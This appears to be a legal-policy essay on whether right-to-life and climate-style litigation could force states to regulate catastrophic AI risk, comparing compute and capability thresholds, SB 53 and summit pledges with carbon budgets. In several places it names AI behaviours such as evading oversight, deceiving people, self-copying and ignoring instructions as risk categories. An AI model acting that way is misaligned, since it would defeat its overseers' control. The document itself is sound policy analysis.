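Supporters can reply that the panel does not have to copy the IPCC. It plans to publish an annual report and short briefs on urgent subjects, and to update its findings during the year. It leaves recommendations to a separate meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July. Bengio argued that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and hinder its science.

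The IPCC also began without precise answers. In its first report, in 1990, it thought scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. Governments still adopted the UN climate convention two years later. The comparison with AI has limits, because physicists had understood for about a century how carbon dioxide traps heat, and nobody understands AI models nearly as well. But it shows that an international assessment can be useful long before it contains a figure a court could enforce.

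An early assessment can also establish what governments knew. At the launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the report was going to every government that morning and that "we can no longer say we did not know". His statement could matter in European human rights law, because the duty to protect life depends partly on whether the state knew, or should have known, of the danger. A government could still answer that it knew only of a possible danger and that experts could not agree on its size. It would then have to explain what it had done to find out more.

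## Could AI thresholds do the work of a carbon budget?

AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but lawmakers and companies have still had to set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, for what a model can do, and for how much damage counts as catastrophic. Older industries also have numerical limits on the probability of an accident, which AI regulators could borrow. A claimant trying to show that a state protects people too little would look among these thresholds and limits for one that works like a carbon budget.

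Five properties make a carbon budget useful to a court:

- It adds up. A tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same whoever emits it.
- It tracks the harm, because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions.
- States can divide it among themselves, although they disagree about how.
- Emissions inventories show how fast each country is using it up.
- Governments have partly endorsed it. They chose the temperature limit and approved the IPCC summaries that report the budget, but they never agreed on national shares.

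An AI threshold would therefore not have to be perfect to be as useful as the climate one.

### Computing power

Training an AI model takes a vast number of calculations on text, images and other data. Developers can estimate the number before they start, which makes computing power, or compute, convenient to regulate. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities".

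A developer may cross this line, but it then has extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model is less capable than the law presumes. The Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of an equally capable model below the line. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

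California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers above it to publish a report on each new model and to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The think tank Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies.

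Both thresholds determine who has to take precautions, whereas a carbon budget limits total emissions. A court could use the thresholds to find that a developer failed to notify a regulator, or perhaps that a state failed to enforce its own law. It could not conclude from them that a model trained with twice the compute is twice as dangerous.

Total training compute is also a poor measure of danger. Training ten models with 10²⁴ operations each takes as much compute as training one with 10²⁵, but the larger model may have a dangerous ability that none of the ten has. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a trained model without training it again. And someone who downloads a freely available model can remove its safeguards with a little more training, which increases the danger but hardly changes the total.

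Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and danger. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 could be matched with 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below the EU's threshold. The real rate may differ, but regulators are familiar with the effect. An analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that frontier capabilities "can also be reached with less compute". Developers also improve results by letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers, and a count of training operations doesn't include this.

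The AI Act requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that it still covers dangerous models, but growing compute budgets are a reason to raise it, because more developers cross it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission describes the threshold as under review, and California's technology department must recommend any changes to that state's definitions by 1 January 2027.

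The review will also have to deal with a problem in the EU's test, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. If the Commission raises the threshold as those models improve, a model that seemed alarming in 2023 may no longer be covered by the rules, even though its abilities have not changed. That could be reasonable if hospitals, banks and software companies have improved their defences. But it makes the threshold unlike a carbon budget, which does not grow when other countries emit more.

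States could at least count compute by territory. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. But most other states train few advanced models, so limiting each state to a national share of training compute would require them to do almost nothing. A claimant in the Netherlands or South Korea would have more reason to complain about which foreign models the government allows onto the market and how it checks them.

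### What a model can do

Many developers use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than how it was made. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as an "if-then" rule. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer will add stronger filters and guard the model more closely against theft. The developer then tests each new model for that ability.

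A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger than a compute threshold, since a more efficient algorithm doesn't help a model escape it. But Murray and colleagues point out that the developer still has not measured the risk. It doesn't know how much its filters reduce the danger, or whether that is enough. It also tends to test each ability separately, so a model that falls just short of the thresholds for finding software flaws and for deceiving people could still help a criminal who needs both.

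The United Nations panel found in July 2026 that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded their thresholds. But the developers still set the thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification". The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess, and concluded that assurance that AI is safe depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

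The EU has partly formalised this system. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose chairs included Yoshua Bengio. For each serious risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or someone gets around its safeguards. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Before release, it must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

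The code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but an estimate can be a word such as "moderate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must do so in advance, so they cannot adjust it just before a release. This constraint is limited, because a developer may update its tiers if it records the change and the reason. The regulator can then see a convenient change, but the code does not prevent it. Japan's nuclear regulator made this kind of change when it reinterpreted its own volcano guide, a few months after a court had used the guide to stop the Ikata reactor.

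This gap may be more useful than the thresholds in a claim against a state. German and South Korean judges held that parliament could not leave the essentials of climate policy to ministers, and a claimant could argue that lawmakers have even less right to let private companies decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. The state would reply that the German judges in *Kalkar* upheld a nuclear law with no numerical limit. But that law required damage to be practically impossible according to the latest science, and public authorities, not the reactor's operator, decided whether that standard was met.

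The code's signatories also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where a lack of data prevents a complete assessment of a risk. This gives some support to lawyers who want to apply the principle beyond the environment, but it is weak evidence that the principle binds states, because it appears in the introductory part of a voluntary code for companies.

### A definition of catastrophe

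SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophe. The law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

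The bill's threshold of 50 people is a political choice, like the 1.5°C limit on warming. An earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill gave the figure as 100, and a later one gave it as 50. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned used a threshold of more than a million deaths, 20,000 times as many. An expert who thinks a catastrophe is very likely under the California threshold may therefore agree completely with one who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely under the million-death threshold.

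SB 53's definition does not specify a probability. A one in 20 chance of killing 60 people is clearly a material risk, and a one in 20 billion chance probably is not, but the law does not indicate where the line falls. American judges often interpret words such as "material", so they could probably handle the easy cases. They would find the word much less useful for deciding whether a state should have forbidden a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish their own thresholds and assess their models against them, and it forbids false or misleading statements about the risk, but it does not forbid any models.

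The single-incident limit also prevents anyone from adding together harms from separate incidents. If criminals used a model for a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no theft would count as a catastrophe. The limit makes sense for a law about disasters, but it means the definition cannot serve as a shared budget for many developers.

### Numbers from reactors and aircraft

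Engineers in other industries have specified the probability that AI thresholds leave out. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. Most such accidents would harm few people outside the plant, because the reactor building is designed to contain the radioactive material.

Aviation regulators have gone further and divided a risk budget much as climate lawyers would like to divide a carbon budget. The accident record showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's own systems, so the regulators aimed for no more than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that about a hundred different system failures could destroy a large aircraft, and gave each an equal share of that risk. This produced the limit of one in a billion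 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure.

The regulators admitted that the assumption of a hundred failures was arbitrary. The limit still works because it is strict and because engineers can test a valve or a sensor thousands of times, calculate how often a combination of parts will fail, and compare the result with what happens in service. An AI regulator could easily copy the limit, but it has no record of AI catastrophes to start from, and a model has no list of parts with known failure rates.

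It would also have to decide which risk limit to borrow. A core-damage limit applies to one reactor and an aviation limit to one flight hour, and neither regulator had to consider an accident that might kill everyone. In the Large Hadron Collider case, the German judges said that the state must make it practically certain that an "apocalyptic" event will not happen. That suggests a much stricter limit than one in 10,000 a year, but the judges did not give a number.

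### Nine models of cyber attack

Murray and colleagues have tried to supply the missing measurements for one hazard, the use of AI in cyber attacks. They modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they calculated the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

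Small increases in several factors can together more than double the expected harm. In an invented example, fifty criminal groups each make four attacks a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by a quarter, the expected damage rises to nearly $49 million.

The researchers first estimated the four quantities without AI, using records of past attacks and specialists' advice. They then asked how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two standard tests of hacking ability. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other kinds, language models replaced the experts, and a specialist checked the models' answers for implausible values. The researchers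 then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. Risk was significantly higher still for a future system that could reliably do every task in the two tests. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success, and they disagreed more about harder tasks. The language models often predicted a smaller increase than the human experts did.

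Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and a court should take that advice. The method multiplies four estimates, so if each could be half or twice the true value, the result could be 16 times too low or too high. But the method is still better than a single opinion about catastrophe, because a lawyer can ask an expert why the number of attackers should double, and another expert can produce data that point the other way. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually use such results to set limits on expected harm, which they consider a more concrete basis for consensus than capabilities.

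Expected damage, however, is the same for a certain loss of $100 million every year and a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100 billion, although people who sue over catastrophic risk are worried about the second. Cyber crime is also unusually well suited to the method, because attacks are so frequent that researchers have data from before AI. They have far less data for an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

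### An AI risk budget

As a rough illustration, suppose a court tried to use a risk budget for AI anyway, and parliament had borrowed the nuclear benchmark to set it. Parliament would then be tolerating a one in 10,000 chance per year that AI causes human extinction, which is extremely lenient for such an outcome. If five developers, the low end of the Brookings estimate, shared the budget equally, each could contribute a risk of one in 50,000 per year.

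The court then needs an estimate of the actual risk. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament all gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, so their answers are at least comparable. The table converts each answer to an annual risk, spread evenly over the 78 years, and compares it with the nuclear benchmark and with the limit of one in 100,000 that the Dutch government chose for earthquakes in Groningen. The Groningen norm limits the risk to an individual, but it can be applied here because extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of extinction.

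| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Average risk per year | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the middle 90% of answers: under 1 in a million | Under 1 in 78 million | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Median superforecaster: 0.38% | About 1 in 20,000 | Within the limit, at about half | 5 times too high |
| Median AI specialist: 3% | About 1 in 2,600 | 4 times too high | 39 times too high |
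| High end of the middle 90% of answers: 37% | About 1 in 170 | 59 times too high | About 590 times too high |

Under the nuclear benchmark, the state wins if the judge accepts the typical superforecaster's estimate and loses if the judge accepts the typical AI specialist's. The claimants do better under the Groningen norm, because even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, gave a median estimate five times the limit. The claimants could compare this with the climate cases in which a country exceeded its share under every reasonable principle. The state would answer that many of the forecasters gave much lower figures, and that all the figures are opinions from 2022. Both points are true, but AI has since advanced faster than forecasters expected, so newer opinions might not help the state.

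The calculation divides both the limit and the estimated risk by five, so every company gets the same result as the industry as a whole. A careful developer with weak models would look as dangerous as a reckless one with strong models. To distinguish them, the court would need a separate estimate of the risk from each company, which the tournament's questions did not cover. Dividing by five also assumes that the five risks are separate, but developers use similar methods and may all make the same mistake.

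Carbon budgets are also uncertain, but much less so. The IPCC's 2021 budget for a one-in-six chance of staying below 1.5°C was three times its budget for a five-in-six chance. In the tournament, the two medians differ by a factor of eight, and the ends of the range by a factor of more than 370,000. The 2023 survey of AI researchers does not reduce this uncertainty, since the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

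The uncertainty in the 1.5°C carbon budget is now larger than the remaining budget, so a defender of AI risk estimates could object that the comparison overstates the precision of climate science. But that uncertainty equals only about five years of emissions at the current rate.

The more important difference is that nobody can measure how much of an AI risk budget a developer is using, however precisely a parliament sets the ceiling. In a climate case, scientists know fairly well how much a country emits. They are less sure about the ceiling, but a judge can require cuts without knowing it exactly, because each further tonne adds to the warming.

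### Which threshold comes closest?

| | Adds up across developers? | Tracks the harm? | Can states divide it? | Can anyone observe it? | Have governments endorsed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Only as a number | Loosely | By territory | Yes, if developers report it | In the EU and California, as a trigger for duties |
| Capability thresholds | No | Better, but only in part | No | Yes, with good tests | The method, but not the levels |
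| SB 53's definition | No | It defines severe harm | No | Only after the harm | In California |
| Tolerable probability | Yes, if the risks are separate | Yes | In theory | No | For reactors and aircraft |

A tolerable probability of harm has the same form as a carbon budget, but a court cannot use it until someone can measure the risk. Compute is the easiest threshold to measure, but it is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger. Capability thresholds probably come closest to serving as a carbon budget for courts today, because a tester can check whether a model has crossed one and a judge can compare what the developer did next with what it had promised to do.

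Governments have not yet set common AI thresholds, so the same model can be acceptable at one company and unacceptable at another. Independent testers do not routinely verify the results. And nobody can say how much risk remains when every model stays below its threshold, which a judge would have to know to call the threshold itself too weak. Governments could set common thresholds and require independent tests by law, as they did for aircraft safety. Estimating the remaining risk is a research problem, and the cyber models are an early attempt at part of it.

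## What have governments pledged on AI, and could a rights claim test those pledges?

In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they hoped to develop proposals for common AI risk thresholds before the next AI summit, nine months later. No common thresholds followed, and the latest summit declaration barely addresses the danger. These statements still have some legal use because they show what governments knew. To get a court to make a government do more, a claimant would also need a binding duty, most likely based on the right to life.

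### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They resolved to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on the risks, and to build "respective risk-based policies", but accepted that their approaches might differ. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and commits no government to a particular policy.

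Ministers were more specific in Seoul six months later. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) describes two abilities that could make a model a severe risk. The first is helping terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit of February 2025. China did not join this statement.

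The UK government, which co-chaired the Seoul summit, announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers used weaker wording, writing only of a plan and an ambition. But they named a date, so anyone can check what they had produced by then.

In Paris, 61 signatories, including China, India, France and Germany, supported a declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it, but a year later both endorsed the AI Impact Summit's New Delhi declaration (2026), along with 85 other countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. That declaration calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary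 measures", but does not use the word "risk". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments.

Governments' wording on emission cuts became firmer in the years before *Urgenda*, but their wording on catastrophic AI risk has become weaker since Seoul. A court looking for similar common ground in the AI declarations would find that governments agree a catastrophe is possible but have not agreed on how much protection people should have. The declaration with the most supporters would help claimants least. A government's lawyers might argue that international concern has faded, although a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI does not cancel an earlier warning about its dangers.

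### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first binding international treaty for keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, but it is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Norway, but only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so all three are still missing.

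The treaty text, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each party to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights. Parties must consider the severity and probability of harm, monitor and document the risks and, "where appropriate", require testing before a system's first use. They must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses they consider incompatible with human rights. The text sets no limit on risk, but a judge could still check compliance with much of it, for example whether a government has a procedure for assessing AI risks.

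The treaty's exceptions matter for catastrophic risk. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A loss of control might begin while a developer is still using a new model internally, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the treaty applies in that case.

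The treaty also lets states choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU relies on its AI Act. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said that the draft treaty often contained "very general and abstract provisions" because it had to suit countries with different legal and political systems.

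| Pledge | Supporters | What it promises on severe AI risk | Legal status | Anything a court could check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To understand the risks and act "as appropriate" | Political | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | To identify thresholds for severe risk | Political | A date, but no figure |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 signatories | Safe AI in general | Political | No |
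| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Nothing specific | Political, with voluntary schemes | No |
| Council of Europe treaty | 21 signatories, one ratification | To assess and reduce risks to human rights | Binding once in force | Whether the required procedures exist |

### Does the right to life require states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely this is. Their argument begins with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, although courts have not settled its status.

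Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, which forbids states to kill people arbitrarily. This prohibition applies only to the state's own agents, not to the private companies that develop much of the most advanced AI. But the right also includes a positive obligation to protect people. In 2019, the UN Human Rights Committee said this obligation covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. Druzin and colleagues conclude that, together with precaution, the obligation extends to grave threats of uncertain probability, including AI. It requires states to keep assessing the danger and to pass laws on the activity's licensing, operation, security and supervision. The article does not specify what those laws should require.

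One objection is that regulation would sacrifice assured benefits to avoid a speculative harm. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues cite, would postpone any regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts precaution against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators choose the least costly way to achieve their aim. This is a good answer to the argument for waiting, but it supports inexpensive measures, such as assessments and tests, more readily than a ban on developing advanced models.

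Druzin and colleagues also suggest that developers should have to prove their models safe before selling them, since they understand the models best. They acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that such a reversal does not follow from a precautionary approach.

### Testing the argument

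The argument is weakest where it moves from known hazards to a danger that has never occurred. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* followed a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In *Kolyadenko v. Russia*, water from a reservoir had already flooded people's homes. Druzin and colleagues are right that the duty to protect existed before these disasters, but the judges ruled afterwards, on hazards that engineers understood well.

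Druzin and colleagues also rely on *Billy v. Australia*, in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered the threat that sea level rise would pose to the lives of Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years. The claimants won on other rights, but the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. An international body may therefore be willing to examine a future threat but find it too distant to establish a breach.

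It is easier to prove what a government knew. In cases about threats to particular people, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to life. A government that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration knew that experts and other governments feared a catastrophe, but it could still deny that the risk was real and immediate. A claimant would therefore do better to rely on the general duty to have protective laws in place, which does not depend on imminent danger.

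Private companies build the models, but that is a smaller problem. Private polluters caused the harm in the Terra dei Fuochi, and Italy still lost the case. States must also regulate hospitals to keep patients safe, even when no one has identified a specific threat.

Many states have no frontier developer to regulate. A new safety law there might do nothing to prevent an accident in an American laboratory, whereas any country's emission cuts slightly reduce the danger from climate change. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must address threats that arise on its territory and endanger people abroad. That rule would mainly concern the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power.

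The closest precedent for such a state may be *Budayeva v. Russia*, about mudslides that killed people in Tyrnauz, in the Caucasus. Russia could not stop the mudslides, but the European Court of Human Rights held that it had violated the right to life by failing to repair the town's defences or warn its residents. A similar duty for AI would cover hospitals, laboratories, power stations and emergency plans. The AI Seoul Summit statement gives this duty some support, since the ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of frontier models available in their countries.

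Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights law partly because it already has courts and monitoring bodies to hear complaints. Few of these can hear complaints against the countries that matter most. The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over the United States or China. The United States does not allow individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, and China has not ratified the treaty that the Committee supervises.

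Even within Europe, claimants generally have to sue their own government. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), young people from Portugal brought a climate complaint against Portugal and 32 other countries, and the European Court of Human Rights held that they were outside the jurisdiction of the other 32. Someone in Lisbon therefore probably could not complain to the court about how the United Kingdom regulates Google DeepMind, which is based in London, though someone in London could try. Druzin and colleagues cite a broader opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, under which a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad.

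Governments could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as they did on climate change. The opinion would address the duties of every state, including the United States and China, but it would not be binding.

Vos (2024), a senior English judge, asked in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* whether the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to have humans make important decisions about them. He was not sure that it did, even if judges read Article 8 as imaginatively as they did in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. But he was discussing automated decisions, and a threat to people's lives fits the Convention much more easily.

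The argument that states must investigate and prepare for the danger is much stronger than the argument that they must restrict AI development. The precedents support the first duty even where a state cannot remove the source of the danger, but they offer courts little guidance on which models a government should forbid.

### A claim about a power grid

Suppose a European country outside the EU has endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul statements and has no frontier developer. Its energy ministry is about to let the national grid operator hand control of much of the electricity network to AI agents that run on a foreign model. Public laboratories already use the same model to plan experiments. No authority has examined whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or what would happen if the agents stopped obeying the operator. A foundation sues the government in the national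 courts under Articles 2 and 8.

The foundation would submit the Bletchley Declaration and the two international scientific assessments to show that the danger is real. It would add evidence about this model, such as its results on virology tests and any incidents in which agents had ignored instructions. The government would answer that experts disagree about the probability of a catastrophe and that nobody has died in one. The foundation could probably show enough danger to require an investigation, because it can explain step by step how each kind of harm might happen. Proving a real and immediate risk to anyone's life would be much harder.

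The foundation has no equivalent of the 1.5°C limit to define the level of protection. Governments never set the Seoul thresholds, developers choose their own, and forecasts of extinction vary too widely to provide a limit. The foundation could propose the accident limits for nuclear reactors, but the court would have no legal reason to adopt them. Its best evidence might be the country's existing safety rules. Grid operators in Europe already plan for the sudden loss of any single large component. If an AI agent can switch off many components at once, the ministry should be able to explain why it has not planned for that.

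The foundation could avoid much of the argument about the state's share by suing only over what the government controls. It could show that a ministry is responsible for the national grid without dividing a worldwide effort among countries. The evidence would include contracts, operating licences and rules about who can shut the agents down. This approach would fail if the foundation wanted the government to make the foreign developer train its models more safely.

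The court would rely mostly on documents to judge whether the state is delivering protection. It would ask for risk assessments, test results and records of emergency exercises. Judges need no scientific evidence to see that the ministry has none of these, but if it has many, they must decide whether the precautions work, which is much harder.

The foundation must also have the right to sue. Dutch law lets organisations such as Urgenda bring cases in the general interest, but other countries are stricter. If the foundation lost at home, it would face a serious obstacle at the European Court of Human Rights. The court lets associations sue on behalf of others over climate change, but in the Terra dei Fuochi case it declined to extend this to associations complaining about toxic waste. Individuals must show that the danger affects them personally, so there may be nobody who can complain to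 the court about a catastrophe that threatens everyone equally.

An EU member state could also argue in its defence that it has little power over the developers of the most capable models, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for them. The state would still have to answer for its own grid and laboratories.

### Oil licences and the duty to assess first

The foundation's best precedent for a remedy may be a case against Norway, although the claimants lost. In 2016, Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Its Supreme Court upheld them in 2020, and two environmental organisations and six young people took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. They complained that Norway had not properly assessed the climate effects, including emissions from burning the oil and gas abroad.

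On 28 October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* that a state must assess a potentially dangerous activity before authorising it if the activity may harm people's right to protection from climate change. The assessment must be "adequate, timely and comprehensive", made in good faith and based on the best available science. For oil and gas production, the state must at least estimate the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel in other countries. It must also check whether the project is compatible with its climate obligations, and consult the public while "all options are still open".

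The judges agreed that Norway's assessment before the 2016 licences had not been fully comprehensive, but they found unanimously that Norway had not violated Article 8. A company with an exploration licence still needs separate approval before extracting anything, and the government had promised to assess the emissions at that stage. The judges warned that the authorities could completely undermine the duty if they often waived this later assessment, as they apparently had for several projects.

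The judges rejected the six young people's complaints because the young people had not shown that climate change affected them personally with enough intensity. Heri and Jamali (2025) note in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* that the judges also rejected arguments about discrimination and Indigenous rights.

Part of the reasoning could help an AI claimant challenge a government that refused to assess a model because it had not yet hurt anyone. The judges said that people's right to information about a planned activity does not depend on whether the danger later materialises. They also cited earlier cases, including one about Norwegian deep-sea divers, in which nobody knew of the dangers when people were exposed to them. But the judges limited the duty to decisions about the environment and climate change. They also relied on a large body of evidence that climate change is already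 harming people, and an AI claimant has no comparable evidence.

### Four orders a court could make

If the foundation won, the judges would have to decide what to order. The climate cases offer four models, some of which need a scientific benchmark much more than others.

| Order | Climate example | Would the court need a scientific benchmark? | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a number | *Urgenda* | Yes | Keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit |
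| Quantify and justify your own standard | The Bonaire case | No agreed figure, but a way to measure | State how much risk the grid may run, and why that is acceptable |
| Assess the danger before permitting the activity | *Greenpeace Nordic* | No, but credible evidence of danger | Test the agents before they control the grid |
| Carry out what you pledged | Cases about missed national targets | No, if the pledge is precise and binding | Follow the procedures in the Council of Europe treaty |

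An order to reach a number is impractical for now, because nobody could measure whether the country was complying.

The judges could more easily tell the ministry to choose a standard and defend it, because they would not need to know the right answer themselves. The ministry would need a method. It could estimate how long the grid would be down after a failure, or how much damage AI-assisted cyber attacks might cause in a year. It could not produce a reliable probability that the agents would escape human control, so it would have to justify part of its choice in words rather than numbers.

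An order to assess the danger beforehand requires less. In Norway's case, the judges insisted on an estimate of emissions, which scientists measure in a common unit. An AI assessment would have to describe what the model can do, how it might fail, which safeguards exist and who has tested them. Governments license oil fields but generally do not license AI models, so a court may have no official decision to attach the duty to. In the example, the ministry's permission to use the agents on the grid is such a decision. If a company offers a model to the public, the judges would first have to hold that the state needs a permit system. That is a bigger step, although Druzin and colleagues would support it.

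Opponents of a project can also use assessment duties to delay it. In response to the online forum post *Would it make sense to use human rights law against catastrophic risks* (Ramiro, 2022), one reader imagined a judge blocking a British chip factory because planners had not considered the existential risk from advanced chips. Courts can limit this by requiring an assessment only where there is a credible account of how the activity could cause grave harm. The German judges in the Large Hadron Collider case set a similar condition.

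The last order depends least on science and most on the wording of the pledge. The Seoul statement is precise enough to show that governments missed their deadline, but it is not binding. English judges would not enforce even a treaty unless Parliament had written it into domestic law. Vos and his colleagues applied this rule in a case about public funding for a gas project in Mozambique, holding that the Paris Agreement created no domestic obligations. The Council of Europe's AI treaty may be more useful, because a court using the common ground method could rely on it even against a state that has not ratified it. Its signatories agree that states should assess AI risks, which would support an order to do so, but they have not agreed how much risk is acceptable.

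### Is a duty to justify empty without a benchmark?

A sceptic would say that the two middle orders achieve little. The ministry could hire consultants, publish 300 pages and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Without a benchmark, the judges could not say that this conclusion was wrong. The Mozambique case shows how lenient they can be. The British government had invested $1.15 billion in the project, yet it needed only a "tenable view" that the investment was in line with the Paris Agreement and did not have to quantify the emissions from burning the gas. *Greenpeace Nordic* also partly supports the sceptic, since Norway won despite an incomplete assessment. León Roubaud and Quaedvlieg point out in *Greenpeace Nordic* that the judges again left the authorities a wide margin of appreciation.

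Judges can still recognise when a government has failed such a duty, as they did in the cases about toxic waste, the cyanide spill and the Groningen gas field. If the energy ministry tested the agents only in normal conditions, or relied entirely on the developer's word, a judge could find the assessment inadequate without knowing the probability of a disaster.

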